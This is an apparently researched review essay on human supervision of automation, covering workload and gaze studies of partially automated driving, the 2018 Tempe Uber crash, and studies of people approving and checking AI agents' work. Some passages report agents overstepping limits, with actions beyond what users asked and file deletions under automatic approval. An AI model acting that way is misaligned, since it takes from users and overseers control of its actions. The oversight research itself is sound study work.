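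*This is your brain on autopilot 2.0* (McDonnell, Crabtree and colleagues, 2024) does not fit the pattern. It tested 30 people before and after six weeks of daily driving with partial automation. According to Vasta and Biondi, these drivers responded more slowly with automation overall, but their responses got faster as the automated drive went on. Their theta and alpha waves again did not differ between automated and manual driving.

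### Removing the duty to watch

None of these comparisons separates the effect of giving up the controls from the effect of having to watch, but a test-track experiment in Stuttgart comes closer. In *Fatigue and mental underload further pronounced in L3 conditionally automated driving*, Figalová, Bieg and colleagues (2023) had 23 people go round a two-kilometer loop in a prototype automated car for 17 minutes in each of three conditions. The participants drove by hand in one condition and supervised level 2 automation in another. In the level 3 condition, the researchers told them the car would alert them in good time if they needed to take over.

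People rated the workload at level 3 about 14 points lower than in manual driving and about 11 points lower than at level 2. The difference of about 3 points between level 2 and manual driving was not significant. Most of the reduction in workload therefore came from no longer having to supervise the car, rather than from giving up the steering and pedals.

This is useful evidence that much of the demand drivers feel under partial automation comes from watching. It fits the theories in which holding attention on an uneventful scene takes effort. But the track was undemanding, with no other traffic and a top speed of 50 km/h. Steering round it probably took little effort, so level 2 automation had little to remove.

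The relief at level 3 came with drowsiness. Drivers said they felt sleepier than when driving manually, and their alpha waves were stronger. Their theta waves were weaker, which Figalová and colleagues take as a sign of lower mental workload. Level 2 did not differ significantly from manual driving on any of these measures. Staying alert may take effort for drivers who must keep watching, while those who can relax may be slow to respond when they have to take over.

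### What the pooled studies show

In a 2014 review summarized by Stapel and colleagues, Joost de Winter and colleagues pooled workload ratings from 32 studies of different levels of automation. People rated the workload of automated driving about 21 points lower than that of manual driving on a 100-point scale. Most of the studies used simulators, and many tested highly automated cars that did not need constant supervision. In the six conditions that resembled level 2, the ratings were 13.5 points lower than for manual driving.

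The smaller reduction at level 2 agrees with the test-track results, since both suggest that automation feels much easier once people can stop watching. The review's headline figure is therefore a poor guide to how it feels to supervise a level 2 car. The figure also measures only how demanding people thought the task was.

Vasta and Biondi's newer analysis covers only level 2 and includes physiological and behavioral measures as well as ratings. It includes 41 studies with 1,482 participants in total. Nineteen of the studies took place on real roads, and the rest used simulators. The workload comparison uses 47 results from 26 separate samples.

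To combine milliseconds, heartbeats and questionnaire scores, Vasta and Biondi converted each result to a standardized mean change:

standardized mean change = (workload in manual driving − workload with automation) ÷ standard deviation

A positive number means that workload was higher with manual driving, and a negative number means that it was higher with automation. Slower DRT responses count as higher workload. For example, if the standard deviation is 100 milliseconds, responses that are 13 milliseconds slower with automation give a value of −0.13. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

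| Measure of workload | Average difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All measures | 0.039 | −0.076 to 0.154 |
| Behavioral, mostly DRT response times | −0.132 | −0.242 to −0.022 |
| Physiological | −0.028 | −0.171 to 0.115 |
| Ratings | 0.226 | −0.038 to 0.489 |

The overall difference is close to zero, and the interval excludes even a difference that would conventionally count as small. Vasta and Biondi conclude that manual and partially automated driving probably impose similar workloads.

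That conclusion depends on treating all the measures as estimates of the same thing. The ratings tend to indicate that manual driving is harder, and the response times that automation is harder, so averaging them partly cancels the differences. An overall figure near zero could mean that the two modes are equally demanding, or that automation makes driving feel easier while slowing people's responses, as it did for Stapel's Tesla owners in busy traffic.

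Of the four results, only the behavioral one is statistically significant, but it is small and its interval nearly reaches zero. Vasta and Biondi treat it cautiously. Only two of the eight studies behind it reported a significant overall effect of automation, and nine of its ten measures were DRT response times, which they consider ambiguous. However, the behavioral results were very consistent, so the small average does not come from large effects in opposite directions.

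Whether a study took place on a road or in a simulator made no significant difference to the pooled workload results. Stapel and colleagues suspect that simulators make automation feel easier because nobody is at risk, which would explain why people in simulators usually find it easier but their newcomers on the road did not. The pooled result is only weak evidence against this explanation, because the test combined all the kinds of measure and only the ratings are likely to reflect how risky a drive feels.

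#### Missing studies

Pooled results can mislead if striking findings are more likely to be published than others. Vasta and Biondi checked for this publication bias by testing whether the less precise studies, which are usually the smaller ones, reported larger effects, and found that they did (Kendall's tau = 0.341). They also had to leave out non-significant workload results from three studies because the papers gave too little information. They infer that the missing results would mostly have shown no difference, which would strengthen their conclusion.

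The inference is reasonable, but the test supports it less strongly than it seems to because, as described, it uses the size of each effect and ignores its direction. Small studies are more likely than large ones to produce large differences in either direction by chance, just as ten coin tosses are more likely than a thousand to come out 70% heads. Imprecision and effect size would therefore be somewhat correlated even if researchers published everything.

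#### What a second task does to ratings

Ratings were the only kind of measure that varied between studies more than chance would explain. Stapel and colleagues describe a road study of a prototype in which people rated automated driving at 42 out of 100 and manual driving at 27. Those drivers also had to make three lane changes and answer interview questions, and they reported problems with how the automation behaved.

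Vasta and Biondi examined whether an additional task unrelated to driving could explain the ratings. In the five studies where people did such a task in both modes, they rated manual driving as clearly more demanding, with a difference of 0.578. In the 12 studies without such a task, the difference was 0.059 and not significant.

This makes sense if people notice workload mostly when tasks compete. A driver can feel the conflict between steering and using a touchscreen. Automation removes much of that conflict because he can look at the screen without the car leaving its lane. But he may find the combination easier partly because he is watching the road less. A lower workload rating would then reflect neglected monitoring, and a manufacturer could mistake it for a benefit. The comparison rests on only five studies with an added task, and Vasta and Biondi made it after seeing how much the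 ratings varied.

### Why the measures disagree

A slow DRT response can mean that the driver is overloaded, disengaged, or attending to the road. Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2020), in *Driver's Arousal and Workload under Partial Vehicle Automation*, used the task to measure how much attention drivers invested in driving. On this reading, a slow response is a good sign, because the driver was giving the road attention he might have given the signal. Stapel and colleagues are similarly unconcerned about their result, and call the load of attentive watching "healthy".

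A second measure does not always settle which interpretation is right. In Biondi's 2018 study, the slower heart rates suggested low arousal, but in Stapel's, heart rate showed no effect of automation or traffic, even though traffic clearly changed both the ratings and the response times. The heart measurements were probably too noisy to detect a change in workload, so we cannot use them to determine whether the Dutch drivers were overloaded or underloaded.

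Brain responses to sounds are ambiguous in the same way. Vasta and Biondi describe a road study in which 30 people heard identical tones with an occasional odd one. Their brains responded more strongly to the tones in manual driving, which the reviewers take to mean that manual drivers had more attention to spare, although workload ratings did not differ. A simulator study using the same method also found larger brain responses in manual driving, even though people rated manual driving as more mentally demanding. These results resemble Stapel's, since people had less attention for sounds when watching the car but did not rate watching as harder. But a drowsy brain may also respond weakly to sounds, so the recordings do not rule out underload.

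A larger problem is that the measures barely correlate with one another. *Reliable but multi-dimensional cognitive demand in operating partially automated vehicles* (Lohani, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) compared five of them in the 71 Utah drivers. During automated driving, a driver's heart rate had a correlation of −0.04 with response time and 0.03 with alpha waves. Random error is not the main reason, because each measure gave fairly repeatable results from one car to the next. Lohani and colleagues conclude that the measures capture different aspects of demand. If they are right, the question of whether watching imposes more "workload" than steering may have no single answer, since one aspect can rise while another falls.

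In their data, drivers with stronger alpha waves tended to respond more slowly (a correlation of 0.26) and miss more signals (a correlation of −0.30 with the hit rate). Lohani and colleagues hold that alpha waves weaken as mental demand rises and strengthen when people relax. If so, the slow responders would have been the more relaxed drivers, which would suggest that slow responses came from disengagement rather than overload. But the relationship is weak, accounting for about 7% of the variation in response times. It was also about as strong when people drove by hand, so it reflects differences between people more than any effect of automation.

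Researchers also disagree about what alpha waves mean. Vasta and Biondi write that stronger alpha usually goes with greater workload and fatigue. If they scored it that way, a driver who became drowsy under automation would count as having a higher workload. Another researcher could score the same recording as showing a lower workload. The near-zero average for physiological measures may therefore partly reflect how the reviewers decided which effects were positive and which were negative.

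Workload ratings have a different problem, because people do not separate effort from comfort or trust in the car. The owners in Stapel's study trusted the automation more than the newcomers did (85% against 68% on a questionnaire). In busy traffic, the owners were more confident with Autopilot than without it (92% against 68%), while the newcomers were less confident with it (63% against 74%). Likewise, only the owners rated driving with automation as easier. They may have learned to watch with less effort, but they may also have rated the drive as easy because they were not worried.

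Lower physical demand explains only part of the gap, since Stapel and colleagues found much the same pattern on the mental demand scale alone.

Familiarity can lower workload ratings even during a single outing. In *Acclimatizing to automation*, Heikoop, de Winter and colleagues (2019) had nine test drivers follow another car on a motorway in a Tesla on Autopilot during two 32-minute drives. The drivers rated the workload at only 19 out of 100 on average, and both their ratings and their heart rates fell with time. The researchers think the drivers were getting used to the car and the experiment, but the fall could also mean that they were watching less closely. On one drive, they had to press a button at each bridge they passed under. They caught 88% of the bridges, but a bridge is much easier to detect than a failing autopilot.

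These scores are far below those from laboratory vigilance tasks. Bunce and Sisa's volunteers, who watched blurred digits, gave an average rating of about 55 before weighting, whereas the Tesla owners in Stapel's study rated supervising the car at 10 on the quiet road and 24 on the busy one. The claim that vigilance is hard and stressful work therefore does not apply directly to people who supervise a car they know and trust. Most of them have to judge events far less often than once a second, and they can relax their attention without immediate penalty.

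Because of that freedom, ratings and response times also can't replace a measure of how well people monitor. Stapel and colleagues recommend measuring monitoring alongside spare capacity, since a driver with plenty of spare capacity may be watching efficiently or hardly watching at all. They had planned to measure monitoring by tracking their drivers' eyes, but a power failure corrupted the software and left them with full recordings from only two people.

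## What people do when they supervise automation in daily use

In most of the driving experiments, a researcher told people to watch the road and often sat beside them. An owner driving home from work has no such supervision, so recordings of everyday driving come closer to showing how much people watch the road.

In the survey reported in *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars*, users said they monitored the car most of the time and rarely texted or watched videos. Camera footage does not always match such answers, so asking drivers is a poor substitute for recording them.

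### Where drivers look

As well as studies of workload, Vasta and Biondi pooled studies of where people look and how often they do side tasks unrelated to driving, such as texting. In the table, a negative number means people looked away more, or did more side tasks, with partial automation than when driving by hand.

| Measure | Average difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All gaze measures | −0.513 | −0.733 to −0.294 |
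| Looking at the road and mirrors | −0.620 | −1.078 to −0.162 |
| Looking at the instrument panel | −0.655 | −0.874 to −0.436 |
| Looking elsewhere off the road | −0.395 | −0.626 to −0.164 |
| All side tasks | −0.281 | −0.513 to −0.050 |
| Side tasks in simulators | −0.756 | −1.034 to −0.479 |
| Side tasks on real roads | −0.109 | −0.288 to 0.071 |

Across 17 samples of drivers, the overall difference in gaze was medium-sized, at about half a standard deviation. Eddine and colleagues cite a study by Morando and others in which drivers looked at the road 76% of the time when driving by hand and 64% of the time with automation.

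Some of this looking away may be good supervision. The instrument panel often shows whether the automation is on, so a careful driver has to check it. Vasta and Biondi also counted a wider spread of gaze as looking away, although a driver who no longer has to steer may look around more to check for merging traffic. In one simulator study they include, people using automation spent more time looking at cues to what other vehicles would do next. But drivers also looked less at the road and mirrors, which is hard to explain as better supervision.

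The evidence on side tasks is weaker. The large increase in simulators comes from only three samples, which differed widely, and people in a simulator risk nothing by looking away. On real roads, the average increase was small and could have been due to chance. However, Vasta and Biondi note that in most of the road studies, researchers were monitoring the drivers or had restricted devices such as phones. The studies that restricted phones cannot show how much drivers would use them when alone.

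### Owners and borrowers

The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute has recorded drivers with no researcher in the car. Dunn, Dingus and Soccolich (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Technology*, analyzed two sets of these recordings. In one, 50 people drove their own cars for a year, and in the other, 120 people each borrowed a car for four weeks.

For the owners, the researchers matched each sample of automated driving to one in which the same person could have used the automation but did not. The two samples also matched on day of the week, time of day and speed. With automation on, the owners had 1.8 times the odds of doing a side task that used their eyes or hands, which is a smaller increase than doing such tasks 1.8 times as often. For example, if they did them in 30% of the manual samples, the odds would rise from 0.43 (0.3 ÷ 0.7) to 0.77, which corresponds to about 44% of the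 automated samples.

The borrowers did the opposite, taking on more side tasks when they drove by hand. According to Vasta and Biondi, a later analysis found that this difference came from mental tasks, such as talking to a passenger. The borrowers looked at and handled other things about as much in both modes.

Dunn and colleagues explain the contrast with a three-phase model. In the first phase, new users are still learning what the car can do and may not trust it. In the second, they may start to rely on it too much. In the third, they may become drowsy or inattentive because they have too little to do.

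This is plausible, but the researchers did not record anyone from the first phase through the last. The owners had also chosen to buy cars with these features, perhaps because they wanted to do other things while driving. Some of their cars only nudged the steering when the car drifted toward a lane marking, which falls short of level 2. The researchers did not match the borrowers' automated and manual samples, so those comparisons may mix different roads and drivers.

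Drowsiness also fits the model poorly. The borrowers, supposedly in the early phase, showed signs of it in 5.4% of samples with full automation, whereas the researchers found it in only four of the owners' trips, or 0.6%. Perhaps the owners kept themselves awake with side tasks that the borrowers did not yet trust the car enough to try.

Other long recordings mostly suggest that drivers are more distracted with automation, but they differ in how much. Noble, Miles and colleagues (2021) found that drivers spent longer looking away when automation was on than when it was available but off (*Evaluating driver eye glance behavior and secondary task engagement*). According to Vasta and Biondi's summary of that study, the 19 drivers looked away more often and their longest glances lasted longer, but their average glance did not. The summary also reports that they were no more likely to do side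 tasks overall, though they were more likely to browse on a phone. Klauer, Dunn and colleagues found that drivers did side tasks more often, and for a larger share of the time, with automation (*Are Drivers More Distracted with Level 2 Automated Technologies*).

Reagan and others (2021) followed ten drivers for four weeks, so they could look for changes in the same people. Vasta and Biondi report that automation made no overall difference to side tasks, but that later in the study drivers handled their phones more when automation was on. That fits the idea that drivers relax as they get used to a system, though ten people are too few to show how common the change is.

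### Drivers choose when to use automation

In all these comparisons, unlike in laboratory experiments, drivers decide for themselves when to switch the automation on. If they use it mainly on easy roads, where they would text more anyway, automation will appear to cause texting.

A made-up commute shows how large this effect can be. Suppose 70% of the drive is easy and 30% is hard. The driver texts 10% of the time on the easy parts and 2% on the hard parts, whether or not the automation is on. She uses automation for 90% of the easy driving and 30% of the hard driving.

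| Type of driving | Time spent texting |
|---|---|
| Automation on | 9.0% |
| Manual by choice | 4.0% |
| A whole day without automation | 7.6% |

In this example, the driver texts more than twice as much with automation on as when she chooses to drive by hand, even though automation has no effect on her texting.

Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues (2023), in *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, dealt with much of this problem by forbidding automation on one randomly chosen day a week. Thirty people who were new to partial automation commuted in a research car for six to eight weeks. On other days, the researchers encouraged them to use automation on the interstate whenever they felt comfortable, and the drivers used it more than 70% of the time. The video coders taped over the indicators so that they could not see whether the automation was on.

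Drivers yawned, nodded and had heavy eyelids more often with automation than when they chose to drive manually, but no more often than on days when they had to drive manually. Texting and side tasks as a whole followed the same pattern. Only listening to the radio was more common with automation than in both kinds of manual driving. Drivers also used automation less in heavy traffic, bad weather and other difficult conditions, which supports Cooper and colleagues' explanation that driving conditions influenced both the use of automation and the side tasks.

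The comparison with the forbidden days is still slightly biased, because drivers used automation disproportionately when driving was easier. In the made-up commute, this makes texting appear to rise from 7.6% to 9% even though automation has no effect. A better test would compare whole days with automation available to whole days without it. The bias makes automation look worse, so it cannot explain why the researchers found no significant increase in texting or visible fatigue. However, a study of 30 people could have missed a modest increase, and these drivers knew a camera was filming them.

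Vasta and Biondi misdescribe the study by Cooper and colleagues in their discussion. They write that automation reduced workload when drivers followed instructions, and suggest that the burden may come from being forced to use it. But Cooper and colleagues coded visible fatigue, not workload, and the only instruction that left drivers no choice was to drive without automation.

Over the weeks, drivers used their phones more whether or not automation was on. A survey from the same project suggests that, with experience, people also felt less stress, enjoyed driving more and became more comfortable using the automation without watching it closely (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2023).

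### Filling the spare time

Vasta and Biondi explain the shift in gaze as self-regulation, meaning that drivers adjust what they do to keep their workload comfortable. A driver may end a phone call before a difficult maneuver and pick up the phone at a red light. Watching automation on a quiet road can feel as dull as waiting at a long red light. If the driver reads messages to relieve the boredom, her total workload may end up close to what it was when she was steering.

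If drivers look away because they are bored, that would help explain why workload ratings can stay similar while attention to the road falls. It would also fit opportunity cost theory. But Vasta and Biondi did not test whether boredom came before the glances, so this is an interpretation of the gaze results. Drivers may also look away because they trust the car or because their hands are free. Two studies in Vasta and Biondi's review found that only people with experience of automation did more side tasks when using it, which trust could explain as easily as boredom. Cooper's drivers fidgeted most on the days without automation, so it is not clear that automation made their commute more boring.

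Self-regulation can be fairly safe if drivers put the phone down when the road becomes difficult. Dunn and colleagues describe early results from a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study in which Tesla drivers anticipated tricky situations or responded to them immediately. But these situations ended with the driver disengaging Autopilot. If the researchers found these situations by looking for disengagements, they would have missed any problem that a driver failed to notice.

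The main danger is a hazard that appears without warning on an easy road. How much risk a side task adds then depends on the length of each glance as well as the total time spent looking away. Suppose a driver looks away for g seconds once in every C seconds. If a hazard appears at a random moment, and she can still respond in time by looking up within s seconds, then for glances longer than s:

chance of looking up too late = (g − s) ÷ C

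Suppose a hazard appears at a random moment and the driver must look up within two seconds. A driver who looks away for two seconds in every six will always look up in time. If she looks away for ten seconds in every thirty, her eyes are still off the road a third of the time, but she has a 27% chance of looking up too late. The longer maximum glances in Noble's study could therefore matter even though glances were not longer on average.

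### The crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle, a Volvo, had an experimental system that did all the driving, so it was more automated than a level 2 car. But Uber relied on the operator in the driver's seat to watch constantly and take over if needed, much as a level 2 driver must.

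The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes the job of the Uber test vehicle's operator. She had to watch the road and the system while keeping her hands just above the wheel and her foot above the brake. She also had to record unusual events on a tablet and intervene in an emergency. Two people shared these duties until the fall of 2017, when Uber assigned them all to one operator. Uber's rules allowed up to ten hours of driving, with a break after at most four and a half hours.

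She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode. On the night of the crash, she had been driving for about 45 minutes, nearly 39 of them on public roads. A camera facing her recorded where she looked:

- While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down toward the bottom of the center console, where she had put her phone.
- Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds. It came about 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road.
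- In the last three minutes, she looked down 23 times. Seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds.
- Her final look down began six seconds before the impact and lasted five. She started to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian.

Her phone account streamed a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but its records showed no interaction.

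The car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. The system never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before responding in such emergencies, partly because of false alarms. If the hardest braking the system was permitted to use could not prevent a crash, it left emergency braking to the operator. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond, so a five-second glance could use up all of that time.

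The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and lack of measures against automation complacency as contributing factors. Uber had cameras in its cars but seldom reviewed the videos. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it identified 18 operators through its checks who had broken the phone rule.

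In *Death By Uber 4*, Marc Green objects to this ordering of blame. He argues that so many routine trips made a loss of vigilance inevitable, and that the term "automation complacency" places the fault in the person's mind. He has a point about the job, since the NTSB concluded that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. But "inevitable" is too strong for an operator who set out with a phone beside her and streamed a show for the whole trip.

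The crash is also weak evidence that watching exhausts attention. The NTSB ruled out fatigue as a factor, and the operator was already looking toward her phone before she reached the public road, so her attention that night did not decline from an early period of careful watching. She may have watched carefully on her first trips and gradually stopped when little went wrong, or she may never have done so. We don't know which, because investigators found no evidence that Uber had checked her earlier videos.

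Crash reports can show that a person was looking elsewhere, but usually not whether her attention was exhausted, withdrawn or never given. They also cover only trips that ended badly. To estimate how much looking down raises the risk, researchers would also need to know how often operators looked down on trips that ended safely. Most driving studies record too few crashes to provide that estimate. Even with 170 drivers, Dunn and colleagues had too few crashes and near-crashes involving possible drowsiness to draw any conclusion about them.

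### Making sure that drivers watch

After the crash, Uber went back to two people in each car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. It also installed a camera that alerts the operator, and reports to a supervisor, when the operator looks away from the road for several seconds. These alerts can cut short the long glances that leave no time to respond, but the camera cannot detect daydreaming in an operator who is facing the road.

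Driver monitoring in ordinary cars has often been less direct. In Cooper's study, the Tesla, Nissan and Volvo models checked for pressure on the steering wheel, and only the Cadillac checked the driver's eyes. Drivers who received warnings got them more often as the weeks went on. Some got several a minute and treated them as a nuisance they could silence with a gentle push on the wheel.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, found similar behavior in a study with MIT. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* reports that many Tesla drivers learned when to expect attention reminders and responded before the reminders escalated. Some used this to continue distracting activities.

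In 2017, the NTSB asked six manufacturers to find more effective ways to sense whether drivers are engaged and to alert those who are not. In 2019, it criticized the US road safety agency, NHTSA, for merely encouraging developers of automated vehicles to consider such monitoring. NHTSA's guidelines for tasks on in-car screens limit a single glance to two seconds and all glances to 12 seconds in total. But Vasta and Biondi point out that the agency developed these guidelines for manual driving, so they may not suit a driver whose car is steering itself.

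Overreliance on automation has continued since the early systems. In its 2026 report on hands-free driving, the NTSB found it again in the San Antonio crash.

Much of the research used early versions of partial automation, so drivers' habits may differ in newer cars. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Prevalence of Drowsy & Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* (June 2025) announced an analysis of more than 230 drivers, each recorded for up to 18 months. One aim is to find out whether people deliberately switch automation on when they plan to do something distracting or feel themselves getting drowsy. If they do, some of the inattention that researchers have blamed on monitoring began before the drivers switched the automation on.

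## Interviews, surveys and experiments on supervising AI agents

A programmer who used to write code may now describe what she wants to an AI agent, wait while it edits files and runs commands, and then check the result. Other people use agents to gather information, handle documents or operate websites. Like the driver of a partially automated car, these users have handed over the work but are still responsible for it. One practitioner interviewed for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) therefore reads AI output line by line, and said, "I have to work harder, I feel like, with AI."

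*The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), which followed developers over time, describes a similar move from doing the work to supervising it. The developers' work involved more checking relative to writing, although they did not review more code than before.

### How the work compares with watching a car

A driver has to watch the road continuously because a hazard may be visible for only a few seconds. Someone supervising an agent can usually review its work in bursts. A faulty line of code stays in the file until somebody fixes it, so a brief lapse of attention does little harm if she checks carefully later. But she has to catch actions she cannot undo, such as a payment or a permanent deletion, before they happen.

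| Feature | Partially automated car | AI agent | What the agent work resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuous watching | Bursts of review, often at the person's own pace | Inspection |
| Need to respond | Rare and unpredictable | Sometimes frequent requests for approval | Repeated decision-making |
| Signs of an error | Often visible at a glance | Often hidden in work that looks finished | Expert inspection |
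| Number of systems | One | One or many | Dividing attention between displays |

Supervising an AI agent most resembles a vigilance task when someone works through a long run of approval requests in which dangerous ones are rare, or watches live as an agent works that can take irreversible actions. Reviewing finished code is more like reading mammograms, where one study found no loss of sensitivity over time.

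People may also rarely watch agents for long unbroken periods. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. That share will probably fall as agents become able to work alone for longer.

One finding about cars does seem to carry over to programming. People who write their own code get regular feedback by testing it as they go, much as drivers do by steering. In *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026), people programming without AI checked their work in shorter and more frequent stages than people with AI help. Handing the writing to AI therefore removes some chances to notice a problem.

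### Approving one request after another

Many agents ask permission before they run a command or change a file. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about these requests and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. When asked about the reasoning that agents display, 42% said they sometimes cut short or skipped their review because of time, fatigue or too much information.

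These answers mix fatigue with other reasons for checking less. One interviewee said that careful review defeats the purpose of a fast tool "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another skipped it when he had three hours to deliver work. Most respondents also said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, so they were partly choosing where to focus their attention. The researchers recruited some participants through their own contacts and social media, and people may not know how carefully they read.

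Salerno and colleagues also cite a finding that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93% of its permission prompts. A high approval rate does not by itself show fatigue. If 93% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 93% of all requests, and so might a careless reviewer who rejects requests at random. To tell the two apart, researchers need to know how often people approve harmful requests.

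In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people with no professional software background. Each supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or rejected every action, a second had an AI model review the actions, and a third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money or deleting something.

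The third group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules. People in this group saw about 11 prompts each instead of 18, but they blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than the group that judged every action. They had personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through under the rules.

If the number of prompts were the main problem, the group with fewer prompts should have done better. People who had written rules may have felt that the rules already protected them, although the three designs differed in too many ways to be sure. Eighteen decisions are also too few to test what happens after hundreds. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and attributed 80 of them partly to automatic approval. Some users had turned prompts off because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds in a session. Reading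 200 prompts at 15 seconds each would take 50 minutes, so even someone who isn't tired would have a good reason to stop reading them.

In 31 of the reports, the prompts did not give people enough information to decide. A request to run a script may look routine whatever the script contains. More attention to the prompt would not have helped in such cases.

### Errors in work that looks finished

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI (eight students and four working professionals). The interviewees checked the AI's output less when the stakes were low, when they were short of time or when the AI had been doing well. Some did this deliberately. Others realized only afterward that they had accepted something without evaluating it. One, for example, discovered that an article the AI had cited did not exist.

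Participants often turned their attention elsewhere while an agent worked. One scrolled through YouTube, and another did something else and came back to look at what the agent had built. Unlike a driver looking at his phone, they could look away because the finished work can wait. But it is harder for them to evaluate work they did not follow.

To measure that cost, the researchers had 36 people complete six short Python programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct. In two it had a defect that made it fail the supplied checks, and in the other two it had a silent defect but still passed them. The researchers had told participants that passing the checks did not guarantee that the code was correct.

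People readily noticed the visible failures but resolved only 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 unresolved cases, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. The table shows their progress on the silent defects in each half of the session.

| Stage reached | First three tasks | Last three tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required checks | 92% | 91% |
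| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 50% | 63% |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 42% | 57% |
| Recognized the defect | 31% | 54% |
| Resolved the defect, by any route | 28% | 51% |

Almost everyone checked the code, but many checks could not have exposed the problem. In a billing task, for example, the code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would. Advanced programmers resolved 57% of silent defects, compared with 17% for beginners, though the groups had only seven and six people.

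Performance improved during the session, the opposite of a vigilance decrement. Participants saw their results after the first three tasks, and this feedback, together with practice, may have outweighed any fatigue. Defects appeared in four of the six tasks, so the experiment cannot show what happens when an agent is nearly always right.

In a smaller comparison, people resolved 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. If this holds up, a single success may be enough to make people less vigilant. But the 11 cases came from six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

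Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognized the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Checking for longer probably helped them find defects, but part of the difference is the time they spent fixing what they found.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found similar problems with an agent that operates a web browser. Twelve employees of a large technology firm ran three tasks at once. Of the 31 attempts that neither timed out nor hit technical trouble, 16 ended with a wrong result. One participant read in the agent's log that three items were in a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart held two. Most participants wanted to leave the agent running and review its work later, but found the long logs tiresome to return to.

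The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with 12 people, it helped them find errors faster but made no meaningful difference to their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

### Changes over months of reviewing

Experiments lasting an hour or two cannot show how people change as they get used to agents. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, examined 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between the first and last tenths of the reviews.

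Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. The size of the agents' submissions hardly changed. Yu and colleagues think habituation explains the pattern better than justified trust does, because they would expect reviewers with justified trust to approve more code but inspect it as closely as before.

The fall in comments is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because a reviewer who finds fewer faults has less to comment on, even if she reads every line. Developers updated the agents during the study, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality, so better code could explain both the approvals and the fewer comments. The median delay before a review also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but this includes time in the queue and doesn't show how long anyone spent reading.

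Even if reviewers did become less careful, the change happened over weeks and months. It resembles car owners' growing trust more than the decline in detection during a single watch.

### More alerts and agents than one person can check

*Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) describes a job closer to classic vigilance. In the proposed system, a submarine technician monitors the security of a network with nearly a thousand nodes while also tracking nearby vessels and planning weapons use. AI flags possible intrusions and gives its reasoning, which the technician has to review. Serious alerts appear in the same list as alerts about outdated printer software and faults the crew cannot fix at sea, so the technician learns to ignore the list.

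To show the scale of the problem on land, Conklin and colleagues cite a 2023 report by Vectra AI, a security vendor. In that report, security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, of which 83% were false and 67% went unhandled. This rate, about three alerts a minute around the clock, is well below the event rate in many laboratory tasks, but an alert can take far longer to judge than a flash on a screen. A team that left two thirds of its alerts unhandled would miss many intrusions however well its members sustained their attention.

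Conklin and colleagues propose estimating the technician's workload from the submarine's data, such as its depth, recent maneuvers and the number of nearby vessels. The system would then hold back low-value alerts when he is busy. They hypothesize that such data can predict when his reviewing will get worse, but they have not tested this.

Several agents can overload one person in the same way. *ParallelPilot* (2026), which is about running coding agents side by side, treats keeping track of the agents and switching between them as burdens in themselves. Multi-agent systems can also fail because oversight becomes saturated before people can intervene, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026).

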